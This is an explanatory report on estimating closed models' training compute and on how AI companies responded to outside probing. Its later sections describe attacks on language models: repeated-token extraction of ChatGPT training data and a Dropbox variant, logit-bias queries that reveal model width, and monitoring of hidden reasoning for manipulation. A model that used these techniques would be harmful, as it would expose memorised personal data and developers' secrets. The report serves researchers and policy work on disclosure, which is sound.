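The leaked summary of GPT-4 listed the number of chips and the length of the training run. Most other closed models have had no such leak, so outsiders estimate their training compute from public statements, hardware records and test scores. Epoch AI keeps the main public collection of these estimates, in a database of more than 3,700 models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* sorts its compute figures by whether the developer reported them or Epoch AI estimated them, and almost all the figures for the leading closed models are estimates.

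### From chips to operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. Analysts prefer to multiply active parameters by training tokens and by six, but developers of closed models rarely publish either number. If they know something about the hardware, they can instead calculate

C = n × t × F × u

where *n* is the number of chips, *t* is the training time in seconds, *F* is the number of operations a chip can perform per second at most, and *u* is the utilization, the share of that maximum the chips achieve. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for data from other chips, and large training runs typically reach a utilization of 30 to 50 per cent.

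OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If utilization was 30 per cent, training took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

When neither method is available, analysts infer compute from a model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

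Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record. With 90 per cent probability, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of about 31 of a "speculative" one. An estimate can still be "confident" if only the utilization is unknown, since utilization usually falls within a narrow range. GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a "speculative" estimate, because the information about its training duration and hardware comes from second-hand reports.

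### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is a good test of the hardware formula because Musk spoke openly about the machines. In September 2024 he announced that Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee, had come online with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Fortune, 2024). Grok 3 reportedly used around 200 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), according to R&D World. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

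| Input | Value | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Musk, via Fortune | How many worked on Grok 3 |
| Training time | 7.2 million seconds | Calculated from R&D World's figure | Second-hand, and may include other work |
| Peak speed per chip | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | Nvidia's specification for 16-bit arithmetic | About twice as high with 8-bit arithmetic |
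| Utilization | 30–50% | Typical range given by Epoch AI | xAI has not published it |

With a utilization of 40 per cent, the formula gives

C = 100,000 × (7.2 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The full range of utilization gives 2.1 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits and 4.3 to 7.1 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits.

Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls this a "high-precision" estimate, based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. That figure fits the inputs above only if xAI did much of the training at 8 bits or used more than 200 million GPU-hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk also claimed that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took ten times as much compute as for Grok 2. R&D World adds that the new supercomputer might have been closer to 15 times as powerful as the old one. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok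 2 is 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these ratios imply a similar number for Grok 3, between 3.0 and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two calculations do not confirm each other, because nearly every input traces back to Musk or his company. But the possible error is smaller than for most closed models. If "high-precision" means the same as "confident", the true figure should be between about 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

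Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. It based this figure on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up the training, so errors in the Grok 3 estimate carry over. At a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, the training comes to $490 million. Multiplying the same hours by each chip's power draw, with allowances for other equipment, cooling and idle capacity, gives 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

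Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over 246 million H100-hours, that implies a utilization of 57 per cent at 16 bits, above the usual range, or 29 per cent at 8 bits, just below it. These accounts do not label the estimate's precision, but Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague. The cost and energy figures are no better supported, since both are calculated from the same number of chip-hours.

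### From benchmark scores to operations

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have said much less about their training hardware than Musk has. For many of their models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. Its analysts fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute was known. They then used each curve to convert the unknown model's score into a compute estimate, and took the median of these estimates.

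Training methods improve, so a newer model can reach a given score with less compute. The analysts therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To test the method, they left out models whose compute was known and estimated them from the rest:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
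| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is fairly good for a method that needs no information about the developer's hardware, but all the test cases were models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate compute. The method would overestimate the compute used to train a closed model with unusually good training data.

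The table shows how Epoch AI arrived at some of its figures for closed models in 2025.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Hardware, duration, company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with smaller Claude models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and hardware |
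| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Training cost and a cloud provider's prices |
| o3 | None | Speculative | Believed to exceed 10²⁵ |

The analysts did not try the benchmark method on models that reason before answering, such as o3. These models use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores, so the relationship between score and training compute may not hold for them. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the method is largely no longer useful for new releases.

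A public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, allows a rough check on estimates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute. He said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, it would buy about 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilization. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmarks is at the top of that range, which is reasonable because both figures are loose.

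In the other case, the business professor Ethan Mollick had treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic then told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction that Willison (2025) quotes. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP agrees with this, but the agreement doesn't show that Epoch AI's methods are accurate, because Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments to make the estimate.

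Disclosures by one company about another's model can be harder to interpret. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴. That is less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor. GPT-4 may have used more compute than Epoch AI estimates, or Inflection may have been guessing GPT-4's compute.

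### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that to continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

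The argument depends on the difference between pretraining and post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to good answers. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a model trained this way could match the performance of an ordinary model with about a tenth of the pretraining.

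In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With new post-training techniques, it could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models take more time and compute, and good post-training data was scarce. OpenAI also had a reason to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

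There is good evidence that GPT-4.5 was a very large project. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI architect Amin Tootoonchian as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and needed more compute than one cluster could supply. GPT-4.5 also cost $150 per million output tokens, ten times the GPT-4o price in Lockwood's comparison. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* takes it as given that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than three times Epoch AI's earlier estimate from benchmark scores. The lower estimate is probably too low, and Epoch AI itself later expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4.

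The evidence that GPT-5 used less training compute is more circumstantial. OpenAI launched it at $10 per million output tokens, which suggests a much smaller model. But a company can pretrain a large model and then train a smaller one to imitate it, in which case a low price is weak evidence of how much compute went into the product.

OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models (the models after pretraining), which measures how well they predict text. Perplexity rises and falls with the loss described earlier, so lower values are better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, although almost three years separated them, while GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Training methods had improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's pretraining probably took no more compute than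 GPT-4's. If GPT-5 had a base model similar to GPT-5.2's, this strongly supports Epoch AI's view of GPT-5's pretraining.

However, the result depends on how well the models can be compared. Tokenizers and training data affect perplexity, and OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text to measure it on. thezvi also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

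Perplexity also doesn't account for post-training, which could have used a good deal of compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the illustration would grow to $200 million in eight months, as much as the larger model's pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and data to go that far before GPT-5. This is plausible, but only OpenAI knows how much it spent. The case that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore strong for pretraining but somewhat weaker for training as a whole.

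### What to count

Analysts who agree about how a company used its chips can still give different figures for training compute, depending on whether they count experiments. Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Including experiments would probably reverse the result, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or to answering users.

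Researchers rarely know which experiments belong to which model. When Epoch AI compared total research spending with final training runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. An abandoned run could belong to the next model, to several later models or to none. Even a released model can be a partial failure. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5 that OpenAI released under a lower version number.

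Reinforcement learning complicates the hardware formula because the model has to write long answers one token at a time, which uses the chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. At launch, xAI presented Grok 4 as having the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and much more reinforcement learning. If xAI divided the 246 million H100-hours equally between the two stages, with 40 per cent utilization in pretraining and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, the total would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision. Assuming 40 per cent for both stages would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

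Synthetic data makes it unclear what to count as a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from compute used outside its own training run. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Models built on other models are easier to account for, because Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained model used as a component. The figure for Cursor's Composer 2 should therefore include the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, the model it is built on. However, the database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. This made little difference when fine-tuning was a hundredth of the total, but it could make a large difference if a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

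### What data centres can show

The number of chips a company has limits how much compute it can use to train a model. Satellite images collected by Epoch AI show when buildings and cooling equipment appear at a data center, and permits for generators or grid connections indicate how much power the site can use.

Researchers can estimate how many chips a site can run from its power capacity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's standard calculation multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1,380 watts per chip. A site with 150 megawatts could therefore run about 109,000 H100s. Epoch AI's calculation for Grok 4 uses larger allowances, which would reduce the number to about 88,000. The type of chip affects the compute estimate more than these allowances do, because newer chips perform more operations per watt, and satellite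 images don't show which chips are inside.

The first 100,000 chips at Colossus came online about five months before the release of Grok 3. Running without interruption at 50 per cent utilization, they could have performed at most about 6.4 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 150 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ is below this limit, though a training run of that size would have taken most of the available time. The limit would be higher if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic or added chips during that period, and it planned to double the number of chips within months.

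Data centres have since grown so large that their capacity rules out very few estimates of training compute. Cottier (2026) reports in *Largest AI Data Center* that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Colossus's successor, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of these ran one training job for 90 days at 40 per cent utilization, they would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations, nine times the estimate for Grok 4.

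Nothing visible from outside a data centre shows that such a training run took place. The same chips can train models, run experiments or answer users' questions, and a company can switch them from one job to another without altering the building. SemiAnalysis notes that there is also a delay between a data centre becoming operational and its chips working.

The amount of compute a developer owns is an equally poor guide to how much it uses for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each leading developer uses separately from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. The size of a developer's largest data center also doesn't set a firm limit on its largest training run, since a run can be spread across several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*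 lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models trained this way.

Training duration sets a looser limit on compute. Epoch AI considers training runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions and sees economic reasons to stop after about nine months. Newer chips are faster and training methods improve, so a company that continues an old run may do worse than one that starts a new one.

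### No firm estimates for 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a compute estimate for any leading closed model released in 2026. In September 2026, it still named Grok 4, then more than a year old, as the model with the largest known training run. None of the ten newest items in its *Data Insights*, which run to mid-November, estimates the training compute of a 2026 model.

"Largest known" therefore means largest on the available evidence, and later models may well have used more compute. Commentators have suggested totals of around 10²⁷ FLOP for some of them, but they had to assume the number of chips, their utilization and the length of the training run.

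Researchers cannot reliably estimate a particular model's training compute from the general trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run on trend a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the best models are not always the ones that use the most compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which put them far below the trend.

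Epoch AI had also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. thezvi describes a huge improvement in perplexity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, which fits that prediction. Better data and methods also lower perplexity, so researchers cannot calculate the number of training operations from the improvement.

### Compute thresholds in law

Estimates of training compute matter legally because lawmakers use compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than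 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The two laws also specify which compute to count. The introductory text of the EU's Act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's definition includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. A model could therefore have a higher total under European law than under California's.

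In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer must also record the compute used in technical documentation, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office on request but does not have to publish. California requires developers of covered models to publish safety information but not a compute figure, so a company can comply with both laws without telling the public how much compute it used.

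Neither law relies on outside estimates to decide which models it covers, but in Europe such estimates could still prompt an investigation. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it suspects of posing systemic risk, and the Commission can then request documents or designate the model as posing that risk. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission may consider estimates of training cost, time and energy use, which outsiders also use as evidence.

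In 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. The benchmark method's error is large enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. In a test, the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, which would have triggered the EU's presumption, but the model was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴.

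Epoch AI found that Grok 3 was the first model in its data to exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected that around 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027. Grok 3 would remain above the threshold even if its true compute were a third of the estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true value could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

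## How companies responded

Companies have fixed flaws that researchers reported, removed API features that researchers used for their measurements, and banned users. OpenAI also accused a newspaper of hacking. Some of these responses protected people from harm, while others mainly made the models harder to examine. Researchers who query a model depend on its developer, which controls what the API returns and who may use it. Outsiders who estimate training compute are less dependent on developers because they rely largely on public records, which companies cannot easily withdraw.

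### Repairs after the ChatGPT extraction

Nasr and colleagues, who extracted training text from ChatGPT, followed responsible disclosure, a computer security convention in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and waits, usually for 90 days, before publishing. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), they first noticed the model's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on an unrelated paper. On 31 July they found that its output matched a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November. Their paper thanks OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the flaw.

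OpenAI responded by filtering requests. Its API began refusing prompts that repeated a single token many times, and ChatGPT refused a request from a 404 Media reporter trying to reproduce the result. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that, within days, ChatGPT was also flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service and content policy. But Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word*, pointed out that OpenAI's written rules did not specifically forbid them.

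The fix may not have reached every service that sold the model. For The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter tried the attack on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model repeated the word endlessly and leaked nothing through OpenAI's API, but through Microsoft's Azure cloud it eventually switched to unrelated text. The reporter could not verify that this text came from the training data.

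The filter was also too narrow to stop a variant of the attack found by engineers at Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models in its products. According to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), they reported the variant to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI soon confirmed that it could extract training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had widened the filter by 29 January. OpenAI had asked for 90 days to deal with the problem but let Dropbox publish sooner.

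OpenAI's confirmation is better evidence than the extracted text. GPT-3.5 reproduced several sentences from a software manual, but the longest exact match was 43 tokens, below the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required. GPT-4 produced a Bible passage that closely but not exactly matched one edition.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* explains why such repairs are incomplete by distinguishing an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. A filter can block the exploit, which was a particular kind of request, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It therefore doesn't fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized training text and could be made to abandon its chat behaviour. The researchers later extracted the memorized text by fine-tuning the model instead.

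The filters still reduced the harm, because the original attack was a cheap way to obtain people's phone numbers and email addresses. Outsiders cannot tell how large the reduction was without knowing how many other methods would work.

Later disclosures about books extracted from models had less visible results. Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by late November, but the removal may have been unrelated, since companies regularly retire older models.

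### Approval for the width experiment

OpenAI cooperated more closely with Carlini and colleagues, who measured the widths of its models. They write in their blog post that they thought of the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. The researchers built a working version in November, and in December they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable and several others that might be vulnerable to a variant.

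OpenAI approved in advance the attacks on five of its models described in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. One of them, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI, and many of the others worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company also sold a model vulnerable to the attack.

This arrangement made public a method whose accuracy OpenAI had confirmed, but kept the widths of the two most widely used models secret. The widths of the other three were published partly because OpenAI had deprecated those models. That reason now also applies to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which OpenAI has scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026, according to its API reference page, *Create chat completion*. The page gives 23 October as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version that Finlayson and colleagues measured. Once that version is shut down, nobody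 outside OpenAI can repeat their measurement.

Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, shortly before the paper appeared. Both limited queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack costs about ten times as much when the two features can't be combined, but it is still possible. At that ratio, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have cost about $8,000 instead of $800, which a rival company could easily afford even if an academic group might not be able to.

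OpenAI had already restricted a related feature in 2023. Until then, its API could return log-probabilities for the text a user supplied as well as for the model's reply. An outsider could therefore calculate the model's loss on a document and use it to infer whether the document was in the training data, a technique called membership inference. Removing the feature protected OpenAI from some kinds of probing, but it also deprived authors of a way to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on their work.

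### What the main APIs return in 2026

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer offer logit bias and return only one log-probability per token, "perhaps in response" to the 2024 attacks. This doesn't fully apply to OpenAI. As of October 2026, its reference page still describes a logit bias of between −100 and 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though it warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

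Developers have had to test models to find out which ones support log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, they compared their results. On Google's forum, J_Kvt asked whether the feature's absence was a fault, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone, apparently a Google employee, replied that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

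| Model | Log-probabilities that developers could obtain |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 series | None; the API answered that reasoning models do not support them |
| GPT-5.1 | The chosen token and up to five candidates |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex | The chosen token and one candidate; a server error for more |
| GPT-5.4 | One candidate in an early test, 20 in a later one |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available |
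| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | None |

The results for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 do not show whether OpenAI was restricting the feature or had a bug. An API that deliberately rejects a request normally returns an error message stating that, but these models returned the kind of error that signals a malfunction. One developer found that GPT-5.2 had stopped working only a few days earlier, and GPT-5.4 later improved.

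Google clearly made the change deliberately, but its motive is unclear. In July 2025, well over a year after learning of the attack, Google announced the official introduction of log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google blog post, promoted the feature with the claim that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Google then dropped it for the next generation of models, so the 2024 attack is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Google may have wanted to make its models harder to copy, or to avoid the work of supporting the feature, but the forum reply gives no reason.

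OpenAI may also alter the log-probabilities it does return. In another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a contributor claims that the API masks the value for any chosen token outside the 20 most likely. If so, NightVision could not work as designed on those models, because it needs the log-probabilities of many unlikely tokens.

### What the restrictions cost

Log-probabilities are useful for more than reverse engineering. A developer whose program answers questions from a set of documents can use them to estimate the model's confidence and send doubtful answers to a person. The developer who started the thread about GPT-5 could no longer do this and asked what else could provide a confidence score. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer described a text classifier that worked until the day Google disabled log-probabilities. Developers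 who adopt a newer Google interface may also lose them because its settings appear to omit them, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

Programmers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required format or to imitate some effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues discuss several ways to keep a model's width secret while preserving some of these uses. A company could let users ban tokens but not adjust their scores, which would stop the attack. It could add random noise to the logits, which would make them less useful. It could also limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, but it would have to track queries across all its customers, because an attacker could open many accounts. This tracking would create a privacy risk.

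The restrictions had no obvious benefit to the public. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning a model's final layer, and knowing a model's width does not expose anyone's personal data. The restrictions protected commercial secrets and may make future attacks harder, but they also limited what customers and independent researchers could check.

Other changes protected users more directly. After the caching study, OpenAI stopped sharing one model's cache between customers, which closed a privacy leak. Its API now also adds random characters to streamed replies by default to make message sizes more uniform. Someone watching the network can see the size of each message even when it is encrypted, and may be able to infer something about the text. The padding doesn't hide response times from the customer who sent the request, so it doesn't stop researchers from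 using them to estimate a model's size.

### Terms of service, warnings and bans

OpenAI's terms of use prohibit users from trying to discover the underlying components of its models, extracting output automatically, or using output to develop competing models. Read literally, these rules cover many of the methods that researchers use to study closed models. Companies write such rules partly because US trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as theft in itself, so a company that wants to forbid it usually needs a contract.

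Soon after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it began warning users who asked about the model's hidden reasoning. The model reasons at length before answering, but ChatGPT showed users only a summary. Ars Technica reported that the warnings came by email and told users to stop or risk losing access to the model. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws. Some users said they triggered a warning just by using the phrase "reasoning trace".

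OpenAI had explained in its announcement of the model why it was hiding the reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs such as an intention to manipulate the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, and it did not want to show users text that the model had not been trained to keep within OpenAI's policies. It also cited competitive advantage. The safety argument for hiding the text is coherent, but it does not show that users who asked about the reasoning were causing harm. The warnings discouraged people from checking whether the summaries were accurate.

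Midjourney, which sells an image generator, went further. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, published images from its newest model that closely resembled stills from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again after he opened another account and continued. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described this in an IEEE Spectrum article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). They also reported that Midjourney had changed its terms to threaten users with legal action or a permanent ban if they tried to violate anyone's intellectual property rights.

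Southen was documenting what Midjourney's model could produce, though a company does have some reason to stop customers from generating copies of protected images. Banning him did not remove any images from the model's weights or keep the problem from public attention. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney with a complaint that showed generated images beside the studios' own characters.

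### The New York Times and the "hacking" claim

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, attaching 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI claimed the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples, had included parts of the articles in its prompts, and had exploited a bug in violation of the terms of use.

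Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that OpenAI was mischaracterising an ordinary search for evidence of copying. In a later filing, the newspaper called OpenAI's claim false and irrelevant. The dispute was about prompts the newspaper had sent to a product it was allowed to use. No one had accused it of breaking into OpenAI's computers.

The number of attempts matters when judging whether ChatGPT could replace a newspaper subscription, which is less likely if ordinary readers would almost never get an article out of it. But it has little bearing on whether the model memorized the articles, because many attempts do not explain how a model could write a long passage it had never stored. In the earlier example, a model had about one chance in 10¹⁵ of producing a given run of 50 tokens by luck. With 50,000 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would still be only about one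 in 20 billion. An exact continuation of an article is therefore evidence of memorization, though the text that the Times included in its prompts is not.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the Times's main copyright claims to proceed and dismissed some lesser ones. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not settle whether the newspaper had used ChatGPT improperly or how easily others could obtain the same text.

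Other court cases show why both sides care how an output was obtained. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in two US cases brought by book authors against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the authors had presented no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works. In Germany, the music-rights organisation GEMA obtained song lyrics from OpenAI's models with simple prompts. The court held that both the outputs and the memorized text inside a model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. A filter that stops a model from reproducing protected text therefore reduces new copying but also makes it harder for authors to show what the model has stored.

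### The case for restrictions and the case for protection

Companies have good reasons to police how people query their models. Some models have memorized personal details, and a published extraction method can help criminals as well as researchers. Companies also risk losing trade-secret protection if they do not take reasonable steps to keep information secret.

Competitors can also use a model's outputs to train their own, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A researcher who sends millions of automated queries can look much like a competitor copying the model. Carlini and colleagues mention automatic detection of malicious queries as a possible defence, but warn that people can often evade such systems.

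Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued for protecting researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They wrote that good-faith researchers often have to break the terms of service because they must elicit behaviour that those terms prohibit. Fear of being sued or losing an account can then discourage them from doing the research or publishing it. Companies offer access programmes to selected researchers, but they can favour sympathetic ones when they choose.

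Some researchers have asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers from losing their accounts. To keep abusers from exploiting these protections, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, or set up a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

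After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI expanded its existing legal protection to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Other companies protected some security research but kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research, which protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

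The law offers researchers limited help. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but this policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the part of copyright law that prohibits bypassing technical access controls. The Copyright Office turned them down, largely because the obstacles they described came from terms of service and account bans rather than from that law. The next regular review is due in 2027.

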